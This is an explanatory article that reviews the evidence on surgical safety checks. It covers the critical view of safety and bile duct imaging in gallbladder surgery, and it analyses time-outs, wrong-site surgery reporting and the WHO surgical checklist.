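Surgeons who reach the critical view of safety seldom cut the wrong duct, but nobody has shown that the view itself is the reason. Many surgeons report reaching the view when they have not, so its effect on injury rates is hard to measure. X-raying the bile ducts seems to prevent some injuries when the gallbladder is inflamed, and it helps surgeons notice an injury while they can still limit the damage.

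### Conditions that can expose a mistake

The surgeon Steven Strasberg and his colleagues named the critical view of safety in 1995, after laparoscopy had brought a sharp rise in bile duct injuries. Strasberg and Brunt (2010), in *Rationale and Use of the Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, explain the reasoning behind it. Before clipping or cutting anything that leads to the gallbladder, the surgeon must see all of the following:

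- The triangle between the ducts and the liver is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower part of the gallbladder is free of the liver, which exposes the cystic plate, the whitish fibrous surface it was attached to.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The method copies a technique from open surgery, in which the surgeon finds what seem to be the cystic duct and artery, loops a thread around each, and then takes the whole gallbladder off the liver. If only those two structures still hold the gallbladder, they are the right ones. This was difficult to do laparoscopically at first because the detached gallbladder tended to twist on its duct and artery. Surgeons then realised that freeing only the lower part gave them the same certainty.

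Strasberg and Brunt set no fixed distance for freeing the gallbladder from the liver, though later descriptions usually say the lower third. The surgeon has to free enough to make it obvious that, after cutting the duct and artery, only peeling the gallbladder off the liver remains. Opening one gap between the duct and the artery and another between the artery and the liver is not sufficient, though some surgeons think it is, because the cystic plate may still be out of sight.

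Many surgeons still use an older method called the infundibular technique, after the Latin word for funnel. The surgeon follows one duct up to the gallbladder and identifies it as the cystic duct if it widens into the gallbladder like a funnel when seen from every side. This method fails when inflammation hides the cystic duct and fuses the common hepatic duct to the side of the gallbladder. The common bile duct then seems to widen into the gallbladder in the same way, so the surgeon can mistake it for the cystic duct.

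A surgeon aiming for the critical view can make the same mistake and free the common bile duct. But the surgeon may not cut yet, having not found the cystic artery, cleared the triangle or exposed the cystic plate. Meeting those conditions means dissecting further up, where the surgeon would see the supposed cystic duct continue towards the liver. In severe inflammation, the surgeon will usually be unable to dissect that far. Strasberg and Brunt consider this desirable, since the difficulty is a warning to X-ray the ducts, open the abdomen or fetch a colleague.

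Dekker and Hugh wanted surgeons to look for evidence against their own identification of the duct. The critical view requires this whether or not they have doubts, which matters because surgeons who cut the wrong duct rarely have any. It also works with most unusual anatomy. An extra duct may cross the triangle or even join the cystic duct, but it does not enter the gallbladder, so a surgeon who has cleared the triangle can recognize it as an extra duct.

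Strasberg and Brunt stress that the critical view is a way of identifying structures, not dissecting them. They compare it to hunting rules that require seeing an animal's head and torso, not just its legs, before firing. They advise surgeons to confirm the view during a pause in the dissection, ideally with an assistant who agrees, but acknowledge that it does not prevent damage to a duct while the surgeon is still struggling to obtain the view.

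### The evidence on injuries

Brunt and colleagues looked for studies that directly compared the critical view with another way of identifying the duct, and found none they could use. One retrospective study had attempted the comparison, but neither group had any injuries, and each surgeon's method was inferred from experience instead of recorded.

The guideline group pooled studies of each method separately, using only those with at least 400 operations. The injury rate was 2 per million in four studies of the critical view (5,446 operations) and 1.5 per 1,000 in three studies of the infundibular technique (10,060 operations). The group rated this comparison at high risk of bias because the two sets of patients may have differed. It based its recommendation to use the critical view on expert opinion.

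A sample of 5,446 patients is too small to measure the pooled rate of 2 injuries per million, which would mean that the critical view makes surgery 750 times safer. *Critical view of safety* (Singh and Brunt, 2018) lists the four series, which had 3,042, about 1,000, 929 and 447 patients. Apart from some bile leaks, the only injury occurred in the largest series. One injury in 5,446 operations is 184 per million, about 90 times the pooled figure. The pooled figure must therefore come from the statistical model that combined the studies and is not an observed rate.

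The one injured patient was 80 years old and had severe inflammation. The surgeon damaged the duct during dissection, before reaching the critical view, so Strasberg and Brunt don't count the injury as a misidentification. If the true injury rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no injuries in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If we also exclude this injury, the series' 5,446 operations are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 1,800, or 1 in 1,150 if we count it.

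Even so, these are good results. Strasberg and Brunt expected two to four injuries per 1,000 operations, which would have meant 6 to 12 in the largest series alone. The gap between the two methods is also unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming the infundibular series had about 15 injuries, as the pooled rate implies, a split as uneven as 15 to one would occur only about one time in 100 if both methods were equally safe.

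The larger problem is that the surgeons and hospitals differed, not just the method. A department that adopts a demanding technique and publishes its results is probably careful in other ways. In the largest series, surgeons did not use the critical view in every operation, and the administrative database that supplied the data does not record which surgeons used it.

Other departments have had equally good results and credited something else. *Posterior infundibular dissection* reports no bile duct injuries in 1,402 operations that began from the back of the gallbladder, though four patients had leaks from the stump of the cystic duct. *Prevention of common bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports 10,000 operations without an injury to the common bile duct, which by the same arithmetic suggests a rate below about 1 in 3,300. That department credited expertise in biliary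 surgery, imaging before the operation, precise technique and a willingness to switch to open surgery. Its surgeons may also have cleared the triangle before cutting, and a run of operations without injuries can't show which of a department's habits prevented them.

### What injured patients can show

Other researchers started with bile duct injuries and looked back at the operations in which they occurred. Brunt and colleagues cite a review of 528 injured patients treated in Amsterdam, in which only 33 operation notes (6.3%) documented the critical view. In another Dutch study, reviewers watched operation videos and found that surgeons had reached the critical view in none of 11 operations with bile duct injuries, compared with 72% of a group without complications.

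The Amsterdam figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often notes on uneventful operations mention the critical view. The video study has a comparison group, but its result is partly true by definition. If the surgeon cut the common bile duct in mistake for the cystic duct, the two structures on display cannot have been the cystic duct and artery. Reviewers would have to conclude that the surgeon never achieved the critical view, even if trying for it makes no difference to the risk. Severe inflammation also makes the view harder to reach and injury more likely, so failure to reach the view would be associated with injury anyway.

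A study that follows patients from the start avoids some of these problems. For *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Sgaramella, Gurrado and colleagues (2020) collected data on operations in 30 Italian surgical departments. Surgeons who said they had reached the critical view sent in photographs or a video for an outside expert to check. The analysis covered 604 patients, 445 of them with a confirmed view.

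After adjustment for the patients' other illnesses, reaching the critical view was associated with an odds ratio of 0.28 for bile duct injury or bleeding. Because these complications were rare, this means the risk was about 72% lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 0.98, which is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 2% to 92%. Only 11 patients had either complication, and five of them had a duct injury. The surgeon did not reach the critical view in four of those five, including both patients with major injuries.

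The exclusions weaken even this result. Sgaramella and colleagues left out 35 patients who were switched to open surgery, including five who were switched because of a bile duct injury. The analysis therefore omits as many injuries as it includes. They also dropped nine patients because the expert disagreed with the surgeon's claim to have reached the critical view. Those patients matter most here because they show what happens when a surgeon wrongly believes the check has passed.

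### Why nobody has run the trial

A randomised trial would settle the question, but it would have to be enormous. Suppose that the critical view halves the rate of major injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two injury rates, 1.96 is the value for 5% significance, and 0.842 is the value for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 15,700 patients per group, or more than 31,000 in total.

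Strasberg and Brunt give a smaller figure of 4,500 patients per group, and call the cost and logistics of even that trial overwhelming. Their figure is for detecting a fourfold difference in injury rates, between 0.1% and 0.4%. A trial of that size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop from 0.3% to 0.15%.

A randomised trial would face obstacles besides its size. Sgaramella and colleagues ruled out randomisation on ethical grounds, and surgeons trained to clear the triangle could hardly stop doing so for half of their patients. Instead of counting injuries, which are rare, researchers could measure something else, such as how well surgeons can see the ducts. But Brunt and colleagues point out that nobody knows how closely such substitutes track the injury rate.

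### Claimed and achieved

A false confirmation is a check that passes although its conditions are not met. With the critical view, this happens when the surgeon records that the view was achieved and cuts, but video shows that fat still fills the triangle or that the gallbladder is still attached to the cystic plate.

Singh and Brunt describe the best-known example, a study by Nijssen and colleagues of 1,108 consecutive operations in the Netherlands. Reviewers watched 65 videos of operations that had led to complications. According to the operation notes, surgeons had reached the critical view in 80% of them (52), but the reviewers confirmed it in only 10.8% (about seven). The reviewers therefore did not confirm at least 45 of the 52 claims.

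All 65 patients had a complication, so these figures don't describe ordinary operations. The 72% in the comparison group is a better guide to normal practice in those hospitals. In the same group's later study of 229 videos, surgeons claimed the critical view in 92% of operations and reviewers confirmed it in 76%. The gap is smaller, but a note recording the view is still weak evidence that the surgeon achieved it.

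Many surgeons misunderstand what the critical view of safety requires. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, questioned surgeons in the Chinese province of Sichuan who had entered videos in a surgical competition. Of the 105 who gave valid answers, 85 chose the correct general description of the critical view, but only five identified all its conditions without error. Singh and Brunt cite a survey of 374 surgeons in which 75% could not describe it correctly, although only 21% could not recognise it by sight.

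The Sichuan videos matched the surgeons' answers. Surgeons reached the critical view in 18 of 99 operations without marked inflammation and in 6 of 61 with it, even though they had presumably sent in operations they were proud of. Software rated the videos first, and three experts then corrected its ratings. Surgeons who didn't know that they had to free the lower third of the gallbladder were much more likely to score badly.

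Reviewers in other countries have found that surgeons achieve the critical view anywhere from rarely to fairly often. Most reviewers use a scale that gives up to two points for each condition and counts five or six points as satisfactory, so a surgeon can pass with one condition only partly met. This is looser than the original rule. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* (Grüter, Daams and colleagues, 2024) applied the scale to unedited videos from a Dutch hospital group. *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used it on videos from private surgeons in Mexico. *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety* (Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues, 2024) assessed operations in Yemen.

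| Operations reviewed | Critical view reached | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 1,051 videos from 31 surgeons | 9% | Jin and colleagues |
| 160 videos published online | 12.5% | Singh and Brunt |
| Sichuan, 160 competition videos | 15% | Jin and colleagues |
| Yemen, 97 operations | 32% | Alnoor and colleagues |
| Netherlands, 283 videos | 53% | Grüter and colleagues |
| Mexico, 106 videos | 55% | Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues |
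| Italy, 604 operations | 74% | Sgaramella and colleagues |

Some of this spread comes from the choice of patients. The Mexican and Italian figures leave out operations that surgeons converted to open surgery, and the Italian one also leaves out the nine disputed claims. The raters also differ. In the Dutch study, a surgeon and a surgical trainee independently scored each video, and they disagreed in 29% of cases about whether the view was satisfactory. Two raters who each passed about half the videos at random would disagree about 50% of the time, so the scale measures something, but not very reliably. The trainees were stricter overall, although they passed 30 videos that the surgeons failed. None of the raters had been trained to use the scale.

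The raters agreed best on whether two structures entered the gallbladder and worst on whether the triangle was clear. Surgeons also meet the first condition more often. In Mexico, reviewers could clearly see two structures in 81% of operations, but a fully cleared triangle in only 56% and a well-exposed cystic plate in 54%. In Sichuan, surgeons fully exposed the two structures in 53% of operations, cleared the triangle completely in 21% and freed the lower third of the gallbladder in 16%. But seeing two structures in a partly cleared triangle is weak evidence that there are only two, because a third could lie in the remaining tissue.

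Teaching has helped only somewhat. After a lecture, a handout and a teaching video, the Dutch surgeons' success rate rose from 68.5% to 82%, but the change was not statistically significant. In another study that Singh and Brunt describe, only two of ten surgeons scored full marks, and the other eight averaged 1.75 out of six. Five of the low scorers then had individual coaching and raised their average to 3.75, still short of a pass.

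Photographs or video would let others check what the surgeon saw. Strasberg and Brunt think a clip of 20 to 30 seconds can show the surgeon's view more accurately than still photographs, because surgeons often move the gallbladder to look at the triangle from the front and from behind. Brunt and colleagues considered recommending such records but could not agree, partly because surgeons worried about lawsuits. A photograph in the patient's file only helps afterwards, unless a colleague sees it before the surgeon cuts and can object in time.

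A missing critical view usually does no harm. In Mexico, 48 of the 106 operations lacked a satisfactory one, and no patient had a bile duct injury. Even if the risk without it were as high as 1%, we would expect an average of only about 0.5 injuries in 48 operations. Surgeons who skip the check therefore get almost no feedback that anything is wrong.

### Can the fall in injuries be credited to the check?

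Injury rates fell by about two thirds between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The critical view spread over the same years, but surgeons also gained experience with laparoscopy and got better equipment.

The low rates of real use limit how many injuries the critical view can have prevented. Suppose that surgeons reach it in half of all operations, that those operations would otherwise have carried an average risk, and that the view prevents every injury in them. Total injuries would then fall by 50%. If surgeons reach it in only 10 or 15% of operations, as in several of the video reviews, injuries would fall by at most 10 or 15%. The true effect should be smaller still, because surgeons reach the view most easily when inflammation is mild and the risk is already lower.

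This calculation leaves out the injuries avoided when a surgeon tries for the critical view, cannot achieve it and stops. Video reviewers would count such an operation as a failure or exclude it. If this happens often, attempting the view protects more patients than achieving it does, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

It is also unclear whether injury rates are still falling. Brunt and colleagues say they have decreased somewhat in recent years. *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* puts the rate of major injuries at 0.3 to 0.5% and describes it as largely unchanged despite better training, imaging and the critical view. Grüter and colleagues say the rate has stabilised at around 0.5%, but they cite studies from 1993 to 2007, which can't show what has happened since. Sgaramella and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the rate had not fallen significantly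 after the critical view spread.

The Netherlands could have provided a national test, because the Dutch Society of Surgery made the critical view its standard method and recommended that surgeons photograph it before cutting the duct. In 2010, Strasberg and Brunt hoped the results would supply the missing evidence. Dutch surgeons have since published several of the video reviews, but these measure how well surgeons follow the policy. To show that the policy prevented injuries, researchers would need national injury rates from before and after it, using the same definition of injury, and preferably a record of which surgeons actually achieved the view.

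### X-rays as a second source of evidence

Cholangiography, the X-ray of the ducts, depends partly on what the surgeon sees. The surgeon puts the dye into whichever duct looks like the cystic duct, and usually has to make a small opening in it first. If that duct is actually the common bile duct, the surgeon has already injured it, but a small hole is far easier to repair than a missing piece of duct. The surgeon also has to read the X-ray correctly, which many surgeons in Way and colleagues' series did not.

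Randomised trials of bile duct imaging have been too small to show much about whether it reduces injuries. Brunt and colleagues cite a review of eight trials in which only two of 1,715 patients had a major injury. In two other patients the cystic duct tore after the X-ray, so imaging carries its own risk. A ninth trial, with 371 patients, had one injury in each group.

The useful data come from medical records. Brunt and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 2.5 million operations and found an odds ratio of 0.78 in favour of cholangiography (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.96). With figures adjusted for differences between patients, the odds ratio was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.07). The adjusted result is therefore compatible with anything from a 38% reduction in injuries to a 7% increase.

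If the true reduction is about a fifth, the benefit to any one patient is small. At a baseline injury rate of 0.3%, surgeons would have to X-ray the ducts of some 1,500 to 1,750 patients to prevent one injury. Across the 750,000 or more gallbladder removals in the United States each year, that would still mean several hundred fewer injuries.

Hospital records can make bile duct X-rays look worse or better than they are, because surgeons choose whom to X-ray. Some use X-rays when the anatomy looks difficult or when they suspect they have already damaged something, which puts high-risk patients in the X-ray group and makes X-rays look worse. Surgeons who X-ray every patient may be more careful or experienced, which would make X-rays look better. Adjusting for age and diagnosis doesn't remove these differences, since the records rarely describe what the surgeon saw.

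In American Medicare data, the apparent benefit of cholangiography depends on the method of analysis. Singh and Brunt cite a study of almost 1.6 million operations in which the injury rate was 0.39% with cholangiography and 0.58% without it. They also cite a later study of more than 92,000 Texas patients that used an instrumental variable and found no significant link between cholangiography and injury.

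An instrumental variable influences whether patients get a treatment but has no other effect on their outcome. For example, some hospitals X-ray almost everyone and others hardly anyone. If patients end up at one or the other for reasons unrelated to their gallbladders, comparing the hospitals works a little like a randomised trial. The comparison can still mislead, because a hospital that X-rays everyone may also have better surgeons. The Texas study suggests that some of the apparent benefit in simpler comparisons comes from which patients get the X-ray. It doesn't show that cholangiography has no effect, because instrumental variable estimates also tend to be imprecise.

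### A benefit that depends on inflammation

Swedish data suggest which patients benefit. In an early study of 152,776 operations between 1987 and 2001, cholangiography went with 34% lower odds of injury. A later study used the national gallstone registry, with about 51,000 operations between 2005 and 2010, and divided the patients by whether they had acute cholecystitis, meaning sudden inflammation of the gallbladder:

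| Patients | Odds ratio for injury with cholangiography | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acute cholecystitis | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Earlier acute cholecystitis | 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Neither | 1.06 | 0.75 to 1.49 |

Brunt and colleagues, who report these results, give 74 injuries and a rate of 1.5%, but 74 injuries would be a rate of 0.14%. Singh and Brunt give 747 injuries for the same study, which matches 1.5%, so the 74 in the guideline is evidently missing a digit. The count includes bile leaks and any other damage to the ducts, so these odds ratios don't apply specifically to cutting the common bile duct.

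The registry study grouped patients by whether the surgeon intended to X-ray the ducts, even if the attempt failed. That is fairer than counting only completed X-rays, since a failed attempt may be a sign of difficult anatomy. It also makes sense that patients with inflammation would benefit most, because they have more injuries to prevent and their ducts are harder to see directly. The odds ratio of 1.06 in the other patients doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to expect one.

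In line with this pattern, the guideline suggests liberal use of cholangiography in patients who have or have had acute cholecystitis, and makes no recommendation for planned operations on other patients.

Buddingh, Weersma and colleagues (2011) reported a much larger effect at their Dutch hospital in *Lower rate of major bile duct injury and increased intraoperative management*. They compared the three years before the hospital introduced routine cholangiography with the three years after. Major injuries fell from 1.9% of 421 patients (eight people) to none of 435. Surgeons were aiming for the critical view in both periods, so a department can adopt it as standard and still have many injuries.

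The X-rays probably don't explain all of the improvement. The earlier rate of 1.9% was about six times the usual one and would probably have fallen anyway. Surgeons attempted the X-ray in only 60% of patients under the new policy. If it had prevented every injury in those patients and nothing else had changed, we would still expect about three injuries among the rest. None occurred, which could be luck, or the surgeons may have become more careful overall.

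### Noticing the injury sooner

The evidence that cholangiography reveals injuries is stronger than the evidence that it prevents them. Brunt and colleagues pooled eight studies with 1,256 injuries and found an odds ratio of 2.92 for recognising the injury during the operation. If surgeons notice 25% of injuries without cholangiography, that ratio means they would notice about 49% with it, so recognition would roughly double rather than triple.

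Singh and Brunt cite a review of 40 reports that compared routine with selective X-rays of the bile ducts during surgery. Surgeons who X-rayed routinely recognised 87% of injuries during the operation, compared with 44.5% for those who X-rayed only some patients. Injuries were also about half as common with routine X-rays, at 0.21% against 0.43%.

Some of the difference in recognition arises because surgeons who see bile leaking often X-ray the ducts to find out why. These injuries are then counted as recognised with cholangiography, even though the leak revealed them. This affects the comparison of routine and selective policies less, because surgeons with a routine policy X-ray patients without waiting for a sign of injury.

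A surgeon who discovers a hole in the common bile duct can stop before the damage grows. This is why Brunt and colleagues strongly recommend imaging whenever the anatomy is uncertain or the surgeon suspects an injury, even though they rate the evidence as very weak. The recommendation can't help surgeons who have misidentified the duct without suspecting it, because they would use imaging only if it were routine.

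Surgeons can also look at the ducts with an ultrasound probe passed into the abdomen, which needs no dye and no opening in the duct. In one retrospective study, 11 of 594 patients who had surgery without ultrasound were injured, compared with none of the 248 who had surgery with it. Ultrasound shows the ducts about as often as an X-ray, but fewer surgeons know how to use it, and nobody has compared injury rates between the two methods.

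### Making the ducts glow

A newer technique avoids opening a duct. The patient receives a dye called indocyanine green, which passes into the bile and glows under near-infrared light. The surgeon can switch between the ordinary image and the near-infrared one as often as needed, including before dissecting anything.

Brunt and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 639 patients. Surgeons used near-infrared and ordinary light in 321 patients and ordinary light alone in 318, and recorded which of seven parts of the bile duct system they could identify. Before dissection, the odds of identifying each part were between 2.3 and 3.6 times as high with near-infrared light. After dissection, it still helped with most parts, but no longer made a significant difference for the cystic duct, which the surgeon was about to cut, or for its junction with the gallbladder. A better view of the other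 ducts could still prevent a mistake.

Two patients, both in the ordinary-light group, had mild bile duct injuries. With so few injuries, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The surgeons also knew which light they were using when they reported what they could see, and the results don't include how often they confidently misidentified a duct. Seeing more ducts should help, but it is only an indirect measure of whether injuries fall.

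The dye works least well in the patients who need it most. Detection was 40 to 70% lower with moderate or severe inflammation than with minimal inflammation, and it fell by about 6% for each additional point of body mass index, though surgeons still saw more in heavier patients with the dye than without it. In a review of 590 patients, surgeons using the dye could see the cystic duct in 96% but its junction with the common hepatic duct in only 72%. Surgeons use the junction to tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct, because both carry bile and glow.

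## What did mandatory pauses and checklists change?

When a French hospital asked its surgeons to stop for five seconds before cutting the cystic duct, they reached the critical view of safety almost three times as often. Nobody knows whether this prevented any injuries. Hospitals have required checks against operating on the wrong side or the wrong patient for longer, but they count these mistakes so unreliably that it is hard to tell how well the checks work.

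### Five seconds before the cut

The guideline by Brunt and colleagues suggests, based only on expert opinion, that surgeons pause briefly before clipping or cutting the cystic duct or artery. Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues tested the idea at a university hospital in Strasbourg (*Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*, 2021).

In December 2018, two of the researchers gave a short talk at the surgeons' morning meeting. They asked the surgeons to stop for five seconds before clipping or cutting, point to each part of the critical view, and describe it aloud to the assistant. The surgeons received no other teaching on the view during the study. Two reviewers scored videos of 171 operations from the year before the talk and 172 from the year after. A more experienced surgeon settled their disagreements.

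| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Critical view achieved | 15.9% | 44.1% |
| Two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder | 54.1% | 71.7% |
| Triangle cleared | 32.5% | 59.3% |
| Cystic plate exposed | 26.8% | 64.1% |
| Surgeon bailed out of the standard operation | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| Median time to the first clip | 17 min 26 s | 23 min 12 s |
| Operation note mentions the critical view | 1.3% | 28.8% |

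The figures for the critical view leave out operations in which the surgeon bailed out, meaning they switched from the standard operation to another approach. Surgeons did this 13 more times in the second year, so the remaining operations may have been easier. But even if we count every bailout as a failure to reach the view, the success rate rises from 14.6% to 37.2%.

The time before the first clip rose by almost six minutes, much longer than the five-second pause itself. Surgeons who knew they would have to point out the cystic plate presumably spent some of that time exposing it, and exposing the plate was the condition on which they improved most. Some of the operations were also harder, since 52% of the patients in the second year had previously had acute cholecystitis, up from 39%. This could explain part of the rise in bailouts, but not why surgeons reached the critical view more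 often, because inflammation makes it harder to reach.

Senior residents did more than 60% of the operations and improved the most, from 7% to 39%. Consultants went from 29% to 51%.

The overall rate jumped to almost 70% soon after the talk, then settled at about 45%. Surgeons evidently had the skill to reach the view much more often than they had been. The later decline may mean they gradually stopped pausing, but no observer was in the operating room to see whether they paused at all.

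### What one department can show

A before-and-after comparison in a single department is better evidence that behaviour changed than of why it changed. In Strasbourg, the change came right after the talk, so a slow trend such as growing experience is unlikely to explain it. But the talk was part of a wider campaign at the hospital for safer gallbladder surgery, which could have contributed.

Surgeons may also have been more careful because they knew someone might watch the recordings (the Hawthorne effect). The hospital recorded operations routinely in both years, so the cameras alone can't explain the improvement. But surgeons may have learned from the talk what a reviewer would look for. One of the two reviewers had helped introduce the pause, though the other scored the videos independently. A stronger study would introduce the pause at several hospitals on different, randomly chosen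 dates.

No patient had a major bile duct injury in either year. At a rate of 0.3% we would expect only about one such injury in all 343 operations, so the study was far too small to detect a difference. Two patients had complications in the first year and four in the second, which could easily be chance.

The surgeon had not achieved the critical view in any of those six patients. This is only weak evidence that achieving the view prevents complications, because surgeons failed to achieve it, or bailed out, in 254 of the 343 operations. If complications were unrelated to the view, all six would still fall among those 254 about one time in six.

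Mascagni and colleagues accept the critical view as a stand-in for safety because surgeons widely agree that it helps prevent major injuries. But the evidence for this is weak, so much better checking might not reduce injuries by much.

A pause just before clipping also comes late, because a surgeon who has the wrong duct may already have spent twenty minutes freeing it. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* recommends pausing on entering the abdomen, before dissecting the triangle, whenever the anatomy is unclear, and before clipping. The assistant pulls the camera back for a wide view, and the surgeon then finds fixed landmarks, including the main bile duct, the hepatic artery, Rouvière's sulcus (a groove in the liver), and the nearby bowel and stomach.

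The wide view can show the surgeon something new, such as the supposed cystic duct running down behind the bowel. Without new evidence, a surgeon who is already sure they have identified the cystic duct has little reason to change their mind during a pause.

### Records, a mark and a team pause

To avoid operating on the wrong side or the wrong patient, staff mostly need to compare what they are about to do with the records. In 2004, the Joint Commission made American hospitals do this through a set of rules called the Universal Protocol. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) contains the version in force since January 2026. It has three steps:

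1. Before the procedure, staff check that they have the correct patient, procedure and site. They make sure that the consent form, medical history and scans are available, and they involve the patient if possible.
2. If there is more than one possible site, the practitioner who is accountable for the procedure marks the correct one. This person must be present for the procedure, and the mark must stay visible after staff have cleaned and draped the skin.
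3. Immediately before the incision, a designated member of the team starts a time-out. Everyone taking part, including the surgeon, agrees on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure.

The protocol has to treat the spine differently because a mark on the skin shows the general region but can't single out one vertebra beneath the muscle. Surgeons may therefore also use imaging during the operation to find the exact level. Of the nine wrong-level operations that hospitals reported to the Joint Commission in 2024, seven were on the spine. Like a surgeon looking for the cystic duct, a spinal surgeon knows the correct target in advance but still has to find it inside the body.

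### Did wrong-site surgery become rarer?

Colorado doctors reported more surgical misidentification errors after the protocol became compulsory. *Wrong-patient, wrong-site procedures persist despite safety protocol* (O'Reilly, 2010) describes a study of more than 27,370 adverse events that doctors reported to a malpractice insurer between 2002 and 2008. They included 107 wrong-site and 25 wrong-patient procedures. Yearly reports of both peaked after 2004.

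Philip Stahel, the surgeon who led the study, told O'Reilly that the mistakes themselves had increased. He was more cautious in *Wrong-site, wrong-patient surgeries persist* (2011), where he said doctors might have become more aware of the mistakes and more willing to report them. Martin Makary, a surgeon who wrote an editorial on the study, agreed that the data show an increase in reports, not in events. He also thought the true rate was higher than the reports suggested, because doctors had to give their names. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate because they didn't know how many procedures the doctors had performed.

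Teams had not performed a time-out in 72% of the wrong-site cases, some of which date from before the protocol required one. We would also need to know how often teams skipped the time-out when nothing went wrong. If they skipped it in 72% of all procedures, the figure would be no evidence that time-outs protect patients. If they skipped it in only 10%, a procedure without a time-out would have been about 23 times as likely to be at the wrong site.

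Nonsurgical specialists such as radiologists and dermatologists accounted for about a third of the Colorado cases. The only patient who died had a chest tube put into the wrong side. A protocol used only in the operating room would miss many of these mistakes.

American veterans' hospitals have more encouraging figures. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* (Neily, Soncrant and colleagues, 2018) shows the reported rate falling 73%, from 1.74 per 100,000 procedures in 2000 to 0.47 in 2017. Unlike the Colorado numbers, this rate accounts for the volume of surgery. The veterans' hospitals were also early leaders in checks before surgery, so it is plausible that the checks helped.

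But the rate still depends on what staff report. O'Reilly writes that the veterans' health system had begun formal investigations of staff who failed to follow the protocol, even when no patient was harmed. The threat of an investigation could lower the reported rate by making staff check more carefully or by making them keep quiet about mistakes.

### What the latest counts include

Hospitals reported 94 wrong surgeries to the Joint Commission in 2020, then 118, 89, 112 and 127 in the next four years. Reporting is voluntary, so these counts can't establish a trend.

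England counts "never events", serious mistakes that hospitals should be able to prevent entirely. NHS England (2026) lists 403 of them between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 166 were wrong-site surgery. The count is provisional because hospitals often report before they have finished investigating. "Surgery" is also a broad term here:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Procedure on the wrong side or site | 40 |
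| Anaesthetic block at the wrong site | 38 |
| Injection into the wrong side or site | 30 |
| Wrong skin lesion removed or sampled | 22 |
| Procedure intended for another patient | 17 |
| Incision on the wrong side or site | 6 |
| Other | 13 |

Blocks and injections make up 41% of the total. An anaesthetist often gives a block before the surgical team gathers for its time-out, so a single check just before the incision would come too late. In the Joint Commission's 2024 data, injections and blocks for pain were also the largest group of wrong-side cases, at 33%.

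Changes in reporting can look like changes in safety. *Urology never events in the United Kingdom* found more reported events after 2015 than before, probably because the health service tightened its reporting process that year. Pennsylvania introduced its state reporting system in 2004, the same year as the Universal Protocol, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory. The system therefore has no earlier reports for comparison. The American count will soon become harder to compare across years, because the Joint Commission will adopt a different national list of reportable events on 1 January 2027 (Becker's Hospital Review, *4 Joint Commission moves in January*).

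Reports of errors can even rise after a new rule makes patients safer. Suppose a hospital system makes 100 wrong-site errors a year and staff report 20 of them. A protocol then cuts the errors to 67, but it also draws attention to them, so staff report 40% instead of 20%. The system would now record about 27 errors, a third more than before.

Estimates of the underlying rate are no more certain. *A standardized marking procedure for ENT operations to prevent wrong-site surgery* cites a range of 0.09 to 4.5 per 10,000 operations. That fiftyfold spread is much larger than any effect we could expect from the protocol. The Veterans Affairs figures remain the best evidence of an improvement, but they don't show how much of it came from marking, time-outs, discipline or less reporting.

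### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization included identity checks in a 19-item checklist that teams go through before anaesthesia, before the incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Its other items include allergies, antibiotics, expected blood loss and instrument counts.

The best-known study, published in 2009, compared patients at eight hospitals in different countries before and after the checklist was introduced. Complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance by Conducting an Audit*, and deaths fell by 47%, according to *Surgical checklists*. The first article reports a 53% fall in deaths, but that is probably the share of deaths that remained.

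These large effects made the checklist famous, but the study had the same weakness as the one in Strasbourg. It compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, so any other improvement during that time would make the checklist look more effective.

Ontario later required its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists, which allowed a much larger test. A 2014 study led by the surgeon David Urbach found no significant change in deaths or complications. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). This result is consistent with a reduction of up to about 20%, but not with one of 47%.

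The Ontario researchers used hospital records and did not watch the teams, so they measured what happened when a government required a checklist. That may be quite different from what happens when a team uses one properly. Ontario's surgeons may also have been making many of the same checks already.

### Randomised evidence

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, includes two randomised trials. In the smaller one, an Indian hospital randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the WHO surgical safety checklist. Fewer patients in the checklist group died, bled or had wound problems, but the total complication rate did not change. The same staff treated both groups and may have carried habits from one to the other, which would hide some of the checklist's effect.

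The larger trial covered 4,475 patients at two Norwegian hospitals. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every department eventually gets the checklist, in random order. Researchers can then compare departments that have it with those still waiting, which separates the checklist's effect from general improvement better than a before-and-after study does. Total complications fell significantly, as did infections, bleeding, and heart and lung problems.

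However, the groups differed in the kinds of surgery and anaesthesia they received, and patients in the checklist group were more likely to need emergency surgery, which would normally make the checklist look less effective.

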